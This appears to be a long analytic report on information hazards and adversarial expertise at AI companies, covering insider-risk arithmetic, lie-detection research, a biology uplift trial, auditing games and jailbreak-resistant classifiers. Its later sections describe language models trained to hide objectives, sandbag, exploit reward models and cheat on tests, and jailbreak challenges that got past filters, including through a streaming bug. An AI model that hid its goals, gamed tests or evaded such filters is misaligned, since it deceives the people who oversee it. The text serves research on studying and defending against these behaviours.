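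Millett thinks a 45-day deadline for public disclosure might suit an ordinary bug in the screening program. It may not suit a gap that lets someone buy dangerous genetic material, because such a gap may be impossible to close in 45 days, or ever. He also warns against testing a suspected gap without the operator's consent and against making anything hazardous to demonstrate it. He still wants people to report such gaps to the toolmakers, policymakers and biosecurity specialists who need to know.

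A software security team can share an attack fairly freely among its engineers and publish it later, because the attack loses most of its value to criminals once the flaw is patched. A team that tests what a chatbot knows about biology should expect a dangerous answer to stay dangerous even after the company retrains the chatbot, so it has good reason to record only what the repair requires and to show the record to few people.

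Secrecy can also hinder defensive work. In 2013 two papers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence, which Lewis and colleagues point out limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on the sequence and the antitoxins. An AI developer who hides an alarming test result from outside experts may similarly spend a long time defending against a danger that doesn't exist.

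### When one person can decide for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people can also cause harm when any one of them can act alone. One of its examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at a magazine, the *Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy.

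In the model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action such as publishing a secret, and each acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the value positive. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the secret gets out because the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether anyone acts.

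Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their reasons before anyone acts, or leave the decision to the group or an institution. They can also set a higher bar for acting on their own estimates, since someone who is alone in favour has probably made a mistake. In the model, with five people and the same numbers, a majority vote reduces the chance of a mistaken action from 58% to 3%. A vote would protect real colleagues less than this, because they have often had the same training and read the same reports, and so tend to make the same mistakes.

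An obvious objection to rules against specialists acting alone is that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with his access would presumably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote among everyone affected might have supported him. The objection still matters for an AI company, because a rule that stops specialists from revealing dangerous methods could also stop one from exposing a danger the company is hiding. The same mathematics also counts against giving everyone a veto, because if each specialist can block a warning to other developers, the most pessimistic one decides and too few warnings go out.

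### Fifty specialists over ten years

The formula also works for insiders who do mean harm. What follows is an illustrative calculation, and its inputs are assumptions. A company employs 50 specialists for ten years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of seriously misusing what they know. That makes 500 person-years, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 4.9%

The next table shows how the ten-year figure changes with the number of people and the yearly chance for each.

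| People with the knowledge | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

This is a problem for the strongest version of the individual claim. If a company gave all 500 of its designers operational knowledge, the risk in the middle column would be 39%, compared with 0.5% if it relied on five specialists. Recognition knowledge is less useful to an attacker, so teaching it to all 500 would add less risk.

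Limiting access also lowers the risk. If only 10 of the 50 specialists can open the most dangerous material, and this makes misuse by the other 40 ten times less likely, the risk falls from 4.9% to 1.4%. Staff turnover raises the risk, because people who leave take their knowledge with them. If each post changes hands every two and a half years, 200 people will have held the 50 posts by the end of the decade. If former staff are as likely to misuse the knowledge as current staff, the risk without access limits rises from 4.9% to about 12%.

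The specialists are there to prevent harm, so the company should compare the two. At 1 in 10,000 a year, 50 specialists cause 0.05 cases on average over ten years. Let *A* be the number of serious cases that outsiders would cause over the same period if the company had no specialists, *r* the share of these that the specialists prevent, and *k* how many times worse an insider's case is than an outsider's. The specialists do more good than harm when

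*r* × *A* > 0.05 × *k*

If an insider case does as much harm as an outside case (*k* = 1), specialists at a company that would otherwise have one outside case in ten years must prevent just over 5% of the outside harm to offset the risk they add. At a company that would have only 0.1 outside cases in that time, they must prevent more than half. *k* could be well above 1, because an insider may know exactly where the safeguards are weakest. If *k* is 10, specialists at the first company must prevent more than 50% of the outside harm, and the second company would be better off without specialists even if they prevented all of it.

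The specialists therefore seem easiest to justify at companies whose systems many people are already trying to misuse. The yearly chance of an insider case is the least reliable number in the calculation, because real cases are hard to count. If the estimate is ten times too high or too low, correcting it would change whether the specialists are justified at many companies.

### Hiring knowledge and creating it

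The calculation overstates the risk of hiring specialists because it attributes all misuse by them to their employment. A chemist who joins an AI company already knew her chemistry and could have misused it in her previous job, so hiring her adds risk only if it makes misuse more likely. If nine tenths of the 1 in 10,000 risk existed before she was hired, the added risk from 50 people like her is about 0.5% over ten years. Similarly, former staff add risk only to the extent that they learned something at the company.

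Specialists may well gain knowledge at an AI company that they could not have gained from earlier study. A specialist can find out which dangerous questions the company's filter misses, and she may have used a version of the model without safeguards. The company creates more such knowledge when it writes threat models, builds test sets and has its specialists pool what they know.

A test set can be a large collection of working attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one AI model write half a million questions for a chatbot, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies. After further training, the model that wrote the questions got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. It relied on one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the same word, so anyone who saw a few of them could have copied it. These questions produced only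 offensive language, but a collection that produced useful help with a weapon would be far more dangerous. Perez and colleagues note that attacks on one model often work on others, so a leak from one company could hurt its competitors' users.

They also note that an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the red team missed. But the red team can test before release, with full access to the model and no limit on attempts. If the company fixes the weaknesses the team finds before anyone else can try them, creating this knowledge probably does more good than harm. The case for creating it is much weaker if nobody has time to fix them.

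Detection tools can also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, a program that writes fake news, to study how to detect such articles. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, when the researchers used their detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

Pooling knowledge adds danger even when no one discovers anything new. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which each piece becomes more hazardous as more of the others become known. If five specialists each keep separate notes on one necessary piece, and a thief has an independent 10% chance of stealing each set, the chance of getting all five is 1 in 100,000. If the specialists combine their notes in one document with the same protection, the chance is 10%. Every specialist would also then know the whole plan. A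 threat model that draws on several fields is this kind of document, though leaving out the hardest piece could reduce the danger.

Some researchers defend creating a danger on the grounds that it proves the danger is real. Scientists who built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA said one benefit was showing that it could be done. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects this as a reason for such work, since it would justify creating new pandemic risks to show that they exist. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, adds that the published methods led to press coverage that spelled out the implications for everyone else. A red team that wants to convince doubtful managers faces a milder version of this temptation. It can often make its point by stopping once it has shown that the model begins to help.

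Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding what to publish should ask what they would want the whole field to do, and disregard whether somebody else would soon have created the same knowledge. Otherwise every company could excuse creating it by saying that another company would have.

### Whether the work changes the people who do it

A separate worry is that people who practise deception become more deceptive. The nearest idea in Bostrom's catalogue is the role model hazard, the risk that bad examples corrupt us even when we know they are bad. He cites studies that link news coverage of suicides to imitation, and others in which companions affected people's happiness and weight. Neither kind of study is about people who deceive with permission, such as red teamers who pose as fraudsters to test a chatbot. Bostrom adds that knowing something of the dark side can make a person wiser, and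 that too much fear of bad influences leads to intolerance.

The claim about character therefore rests mainly on an analogy and has little direct support. Comparing red teamers with other engineers wouldn't settle it, because people who enjoy deceiving others may be more likely to choose red teaming. A researcher would have to measure the same people's honesty before they started the job and again some years later.

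Critics also say that a team of attack specialists will see hostile intent where there is none. Bostrom calls this the mindset hazard too, but he says only that too much knowledge of people's darker motives may "perhaps" make us cynical, and he supports this with a warning from Nietzsche about studying too much history. Bostrom also describes two opposing responses to information hazards, without choosing between them, and one offers a better argument. It holds that scholars tend to overrate the importance of their own field, so outsiders should help decide which research to promote. Attack specialists are probably no exception, and if they alone decide which users to block, they may block too many honest ones. A company could check this by giving the same conversations, most of them harmless, to its attack specialists and to other staff, and comparing how many harmless users each group would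 turn away.

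## Experiments on people: detecting lies, recognising targets and using dangerous information

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether experience of deception makes people better at noticing it, by comparing people who deal with liars in their jobs to people who don't. In a typical experiment, participants watch short videos of strangers, about half of whom are lying, and say who is telling the truth. Someone guessing would be right about half the time. These studies apply to AI developers only by analogy.

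*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether statements by 4,435 others were true. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, since people tend to believe what they hear. The paper left out studies that trained the judges, so the 54% describes people who relied on what they already knew.

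Professionals don't seem to be much better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006) pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other members of the public. People with more experience or confidence weren't significantly more accurate either. An AI company that hires a former detective to spot dishonest users can't assume that her experience or confidence makes her good at it.

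### Why experience teaches so little

Most of these experiments leave out the questioning that police officers do at work. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) tested whether this omission explains officers' poor results. Thirty criminal investigators, with an average of almost 22 years in the police, each questioned a student who either had or hadn't taken part in a mock drug deal. They could run the interrogation however they liked. Each also watched a video of a colleague's interrogation. In both cases they judged 17 of the 30 students correctly (56.7%), a result that guessing could easily produce.

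The students had little to lose, and real suspects may be easier to read. Hartwig describes two studies in which police officers watched real suspects and judged about 65% of the statements correctly. But officers did no better than chance in another study, where they watched people publicly appeal for help finding missing relatives they had murdered. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank, 1999) reports high accuracy in two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists, all with a special interest or skill in deception. A company might therefore find someone who is good at detecting lies, but it would have to test the candidates.

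One reason for the poor results is that liars give little away. Hartwig cites a review of 158 possible signs of lying, which found that few were connected with lying, and those only weakly. People all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact, and police officers, judges and customs officers tend to agree. The belief also appeared in the most influential police interrogation manual, written by people who said they had trained more than 150,000 investigators. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) note that law enforcement assumes, with little if any evidence, that investigators can become very good judges of truth. An AI company that hires from a profession may also take on that profession's mistaken beliefs.

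Another likely reason is that lie-catchers seldom find out whether they were right. A customs officer never learns what was in the suitcases she didn't search. If she finds smuggled goods, she may credit a theory about nervous travellers that had nothing to do with her success. Similarly, an AI developer who closes a suspicious account will rarely learn whether the user was planning an attack or writing an essay, so ten years of such decisions might teach her very little. A company could help by following up some of these decisions, including ones where it took no action.

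### Prisoners, good liars and burglars

If feedback improves lie detection, criminals should be better at it than the police, because a criminal who trusts the wrong person soon finds out. Granhag, Andersson and colleagues (2004) found in *Imprisoned knowledge* that prisoners had less stereotyped beliefs about lying than prison staff and students. The survey included 107 prisoners, 103 staff and 116 students, according to *Deception detection*, a thesis on prisoners' knowledge of lying.

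Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2004), in *Suspicious minds*, then tested whether such beliefs help in practice. They showed 52 prisoners and 52 college students videos of witnesses who were either lying or telling the truth about an event. The prisoners caught more of the lies, but they were no better at recognising the truth and had a strong tendency to call people liars, which would help them catch more lies even if they couldn't tell lies from truth. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because the prisoners' overall accuracy was above chance. The students' accuracy wasn't, but the gap between the two groups may still be too small to mean much. Prisoners also differ from students in age, education and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a criminal career.

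A chatbot company's reviewer who was as suspicious as the prisoners would catch more of the dishonest users but also turn away a lot of honest ones. The prisoners' suspicion gives some support to the worry that attack specialists see hostile intent where there is none, though prisoners are a poor stand-in for security staff.

In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) describe their experiment, published in 2012, on whether good liars are also good at catching lies. Fifty-one adults in groups of five or six took turns speaking for about 20 seconds on a subject such as a smoking ban, giving either their real opinion or a false one, while the others judged whether they meant it. There were £50 prizes for the most believable speaker and the most accurate judge. The better liars were also better judges, and neither general nor emotional intelligence seemed to explain the link.

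The same group found the link again in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015), although two earlier studies by other researchers had not. In those two studies the liar and the judge did not interact live, which may explain the difference. In the group's own experiments, people took longer to begin a false statement than a true one, judges picked up on the delay, and good liars were better at hiding it. This cue is of little use to someone reading chat logs, because users may pause for reasons unrelated to lying.

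Of the evidence here, these two experiments come closest to supporting Machiavelli's view that a prince should know how to deceive as well as how to spot deception. But they measured existing skill and did not test whether practising lying makes people better at detecting lies. Some people may simply be good at both. A company could use the result to choose between applicants, but it has no reason to train its designers to lie.

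Burglars may learn more from their work than liars do, because a burglar who picks the wrong house finds out the same night. Logie, Wright and Decker (1992), and later Nee and colleagues, tested how well burglars and groups such as police officers, householders and students noticed the features of a house that matter to a burglar. Burglars generally noticed more than people with no experience of burglary. Noticing a good target is closer to a product designer's problem than judging a stranger's honesty is, since the designer wants to know which part of her product a criminal would target first. But she could learn that from a few afternoons with a former fraudster, which favours the access claim. The skill may also be narrow, as being able to assess houses probably doesn't help anyone find the weak point in a refund system.

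### Teaching a method

Hartwig got much better results when she stopped relying on what interrogators had already learned and taught them to hold back their evidence while questioning a suspect. An innocent suspect usually thinks the truth will clear him and describes what happened. A guilty one has to decide what to admit, and if he doesn't know what evidence the police have, he tends to leave out or deny the incriminating parts, so his account contradicts the evidence.

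She first tested only the effect of when interrogators revealed their evidence. Students either stole money from a briefcase in a shop or visited the same shop and touched the briefcase for an innocent reason, so witnesses and fingerprints pointed to both groups. Interrogators revealed this evidence at either the start or the end. Other students who watched the videos correctly judged whether someone was lying just over 60% of the time when the evidence came last and just over 40% when it came first.

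For the main experiment, Hartwig recruited 82 police trainees and gave half of them about three hours of training in picking out the incriminating facts in a case file and planning questions around them. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the crime, for example, the trainee would first ask the suspect to describe the day in his own words, then ask whether he owned a car, what it looked like and where he had driven it, and mention the witness only at the end. The training did not cover body language or other signs of lying. Each of the 82 trainees then interrogated one mock suspect. The trained group judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly and the untrained group 56.1%.

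With 41 trainees in each group, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 48 percentage points, but even the low end would be a large gain from three hours of training. The trained group's 85.4% is more fairly compared with the untrained trainees' result than with the 56.7% scored by investigators with two decades of experience, because the investigators had less evidence to work with.

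Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects*, tested a later version of the method on 78 members of the public in China. One group had no training, another had about 20 minutes of instruction, and the third had the same instruction, then about half an hour of practice, with feedback, on two AI characters that played lying suspects. Each participant then interviewed one human suspect by video for up to ten minutes. Each group of 26 interviewed 13 liars and 13 honest suspects, and the table shows how many they judged correctly.

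| Training | Liars | Honest suspects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 46.2% |
| Instruction | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 61.5% |
| Instruction and AI practice | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 88.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from believing honest people. The untrained interviewers caught most of the liars but also disbelieved 10 of the 13 honest suspects. Recognising honesty, the opposite of the prisoners' suspicion, is more useful than catching liars to a company that worries about turning away honest users.

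Li and colleagues are cautious about the benefit of the practice sessions. The group that practised did clearly better than the untrained group, but its lead over the group that only had instruction narrowly missed statistical significance. The trained groups also had to pass a comprehension test before taking part, which may have removed weaker participants. Practice didn't make people use the taught technique more often in the real interview, so it isn't clear why their judgement improved.

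Two other results are less encouraging. In one experiment, police investigators learned to ask suspects how they had planned their stated intentions. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for untrained colleagues, a difference that could have been due to chance. Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments*, showed 30 serving officers 12 interviews each. The officers were right 68% of the time after interviews that used a related technique, the tactical use of evidence, but less often after interviews that used Hartwig's technique.

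A method seems to help more than personal experience of crime or policing. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) reached a compatible conclusion from a set of meta-analyses, finding that it is easier to improve lie detection by making liars and honest people behave differently than by teaching people which signs to look for. This favours recognition knowledge over operational knowledge. The trainees never had to plan a theft or tell a convincing lie, but they needed a good account of how a liar thinks, written by people who had spent years studying liars. A company could get the same benefit by bringing in a specialist to design the procedure and then teaching it to everyone else.

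The method isn't easy to apply to a chatbot, however, because it relies on the suspect not knowing what the interrogator knows, and a user knows what he has typed. A reviewer would need evidence that the user isn't aware of, such as a link to another account. A user who has read about the method could also prepare a story that fits everything the company might have found.

Even very good judges would wrongly accuse many real users, because most users are honest. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 users lie about why they want something. People with the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found would catch 47 of the liars and wrongly accuse about 3,860 honest users. Hartwig's trained interrogators recognised about 86% of liars and 85% of honest suspects. At those rates they would catch 86 liars and still accuse about 1,485 honest users, so only about one accusation in 18 would be right. That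 may be accurate enough for choosing which conversations to review further, but it is too inaccurate to justify closing accounts.

Lie detection is also only a small part of adversarial expertise. Designers more often have to predict what an opponent will do, and Hamman and colleagues (2017) tried teaching cybersecurity students game theory to help them do this. Researchers can test in a classroom whether students reason better about an opponent. To find out whether those students go on to build safer products, researchers would have to follow them into their jobs and count the weaknesses in what they made.

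### Whether dangerous information is enough

The case against spreading adversarial expertise assumes that people who get dangerous information can use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet without language models. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

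The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five laboratory tasks. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and three of them formed the core series. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but they had no instructions and couldn't ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

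Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Too few people finished to show whether the models helped or hindered. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the 6.6% rate without models is about right, the models could have lowered a novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points or raised it by almost 11. That range is an estimate of *U*, the uplift in the inequality from the first section, and even one percentage point would matter for a weapon that could kill thousands.

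Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting far more people to finish (18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models). At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they also added an analysis that pooled the results. They estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

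Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, those who had the models became less confident in them, while those who didn't became more convinced that the models would have helped. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The models gave workable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often got the specifics wrong in others, and a novice may not be able to tell which answers are correct.

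For an AI company, the low success rate in both groups may be more informative than the difference between them. All 153 participants could use the public internet, but only 9 completed the core sequence. This suggests that a designer who reads a general account of biological threats is still far from being able to carry out an attack. It also counts against treating 500 designers with recognition knowledge as 500 potential attackers.

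Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial is a poor guide to the worst case. Participants had it easier than a real attacker in some ways, since they didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks and ask friends for help. The trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. It also didn't include people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", such as trained biologists, who might get far more out of a leaked threat model than an undergraduate.

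Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from language models because they can tell when an answer is wrong and know what to ask next. If so, the knowledge needed to recognise wrong answers is more dangerous than it sounds. A reviewer needs it to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, but an attacker could use it to discard wrong answers.

Laboratory work also takes practical skill, so novices work slowly however much they have read. Many of an AI company's secrets take no such skill to use. For example, anyone who can copy and paste can use a phrase that gets past a chatbot's safeguards.

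## Tests of AI systems by people who attack or audit them

Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted safety researchers to study how somebody would build a malevolent AI system. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a language model with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to identify the objective.

The objective involved reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes for high scores. The builders first trained their chatbot on documents that described supposed mistakes, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes, and it began to exploit others that had appeared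 only in the documents. Finally, they trained it to conceal this when asked.

The auditing teams knew nothing about the objective or the training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's internal activity or to the training data, which contained documents about reward models. Because only one team worked under these limits, it is unclear which limit mattered more, or whether the team would have failed anyway.

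These auditors took no part in building the model, so the three teams that detected the deception did so without having learned to produce it. This counts against the idea that detecting deception takes operational knowledge. But all of the auditors were AI researchers, so the game doesn't show how well someone without their background would do.

The builders knew the answer, so they could then try eight auditing techniques on the same model and see which ones led to it. Someone who audits an ordinary product rarely gets such feedback.

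*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game involving models that hide how capable they are. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, questioning the models from outside was not enough to identify them.

### Repeating the game with an AI auditor

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They made 56 models by teaching each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it, and using one of two methods to train the models to conceal it.

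Before any audit began, the builders found that newly trained models often admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, so they had to deliberately provoke confessions and train the models to stop making them. Someone who skipped this step might have mistaken an easy confession for proof that auditing works.

In each audit, the agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the average success rate with ordinary chat alone and with some of the extra tools.

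| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The best tool, in which a second AI model wrote varied test prompts | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt the audits because models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. Success also depended heavily on how the builders had made the model. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where most tools made it do worse than chat alone. A company that tested its auditors only on easy models would greatly overestimate their ability.

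Agents often had the right clue and failed to use it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The transcripts contained direct descriptions of this, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. A tool that labels parts of a model's internal activity detected signs of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. The same tool worked better on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. On the easiest version of that model, it raised agents' success from 1 audit in 16 to 8 in 16.

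Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. An auditor who knew how programmers cheat on tests might have thought of the right hypothesis much sooner. This is a reason to value recognition knowledge, though people may not make the same mistakes as an AI agent. The audits were also easier than real ones in some ways. The agent knew there was something to find, and behaviour that researchers plant with narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops by accident.

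### Turning written rules into a filter

Auditors look for problems in the model itself, but a company must also guard against users who try to get a well-behaved model to do harm. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a subject, which makes it particularly useful to a novice, who needs help with many steps and can't check the answers.

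Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds a filter against universal jailbreaks.

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the example for chemical weapons, the filter should permit explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals.
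2. A language model without safety training writes a large number of questions and answers for every item on the list.
3. Other programs translate and reword this material and disguise some of it in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the result, one to check what the user asks and the other to check what the chatbot answers.

The second classifier works while the chatbot is still writing. After each word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A chatbot can't take back text that a user has already read, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Training gradually takes account of this. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* pieces of text, the training uses

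(1 − *w*) × *p*ₜ + *w* × max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

and raises *w* from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable.

Most of this is automatic, so an engineer could run it without knowing any chemistry. Specialist knowledge helps with writing the rules, choosing the test questions and judging the answers. Sharma and colleagues credit three of the paper's roughly 40 authors with expertise in the areas of harm.

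The rules about harmless content need as much care as those about harmful content. An early version of the filter, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic then wrote a much longer list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and made the training material more varied. With these changes, a filter for the same subjects refused about 1.7%. These results don't show how much the longer list contributed, but writing it requires someone who knows what chemists and students normally ask.

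The choice of questions also affects the result. When Sharma and colleagues gave attackers ten forbidden questions, more than 30 reports included a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, and only four included one to the hardest. They recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, which takes a good threat model. They also had to choose questions safe to show to hundreds of strangers, which may not be the questions that matter most.

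In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers try to make a chatbot behave badly. They found that only people with subject knowledge could judge some of the attacks. Most people can't tell, for example, whether instructions for making a dangerous chemical would work.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model for this job. They collected answers from a model without safeguards, turned the recurring points into a marking scheme, and counted how many of those points each attacker's answer contained. The scheme measured how closely an answer resembled the unguarded model's answers, so a mistake that the unguarded model kept making could earn marks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the marking did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from information that would really help somebody. Some of the highest scores went to very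 long answers that collected marks by covering many topics, and a chemist would probably have scored them lower.

### The trials of 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them, including professors, experienced red teamers and newcomers, spent a total of more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. Nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even when Sharma and colleagues combined all of a person's reports.

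This version refused 44% of ordinary conversations. A filter that refused everything would withstand any number of hours of attacks, so the result is weak evidence about whether a usable product could withstand them.

An apparent universal jailbreak in one report relied on a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more pieces of text after the filter had flagged an answer. Preventing this error required careful software engineering but no knowledge of weapons.

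Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the filter would hinder a real attacker. If making a weapon takes *N* steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one, the chance of getting detailed answers about all of them is 0.6^*N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call the calculation illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. An attacker who already knew the hardest steps would do much better, so the filter probably gives less protection against a trained chemist than against a novice.

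Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports the best-known result, from a separate test of an improved filter on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Without the filter, 86% of the prompts worked, and with it 4.4% did. Refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points, which could have been due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the system cost 23.7% more.

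In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a system with the filter to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Valen Tagliabue was the first to finish, and Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, were the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp finished with a jailbreak that was borderline universal, and Andres Aldana also passed all eight. The four entrants shared $55,000. The announcement doesn't give their backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether knowledge of chemistry helped.

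Participants may not have needed any training in chemistry, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which gave them some of a chemist's judgement. A real attacker without that training would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas a company could normally respond to attacks as it noticed them.

The challenge also shows what people can add to automatic tests. Sharma and colleagues had tested the filter with machine-written prompts, and no single disguise got answers to all ten questions in that test. They took this as a sign that the filter could stop universal jailbreaks, but people in the challenge found one within a week.

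### The 2026 version

Anthropic's staff kept testing the filter after the challenge and found a weakness in its design. Each of the two classifiers checked only part of a conversation, so harmful content could get past both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks the answer together with the question. This supports premise 3, that designers have to understand an attack to resist it, because the attacks led directly to a better design. Blocking each attack separately would have been what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia.

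Reading everything together took about 50% more computing, so the team added a lighter first check that passed only suspicious conversations to the full filter. In the final version, the first check reads the chatbot's internal activity as it writes, which adds almost no computing because the chatbot has already produced that activity. It sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second check. Over a month of real traffic, the whole system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

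People attacked each version for money. The next table shows the number of serious weaknesses. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it drew out answers with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers on more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Serious weaknesses | Attackers' queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
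| One filter for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter followed by a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The downward trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the final version were as easy to break per query as the oldest one, a difference at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the prizes and half of the questions partway through.

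The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later reported defeating filters of this kind. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat many defences that had looked strong. A company therefore can't treat a good result as permanent. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular attacks by people because a team that relies only on machine-written tests may end up with a filter that is good at little except passing those tests.

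### What testers look for

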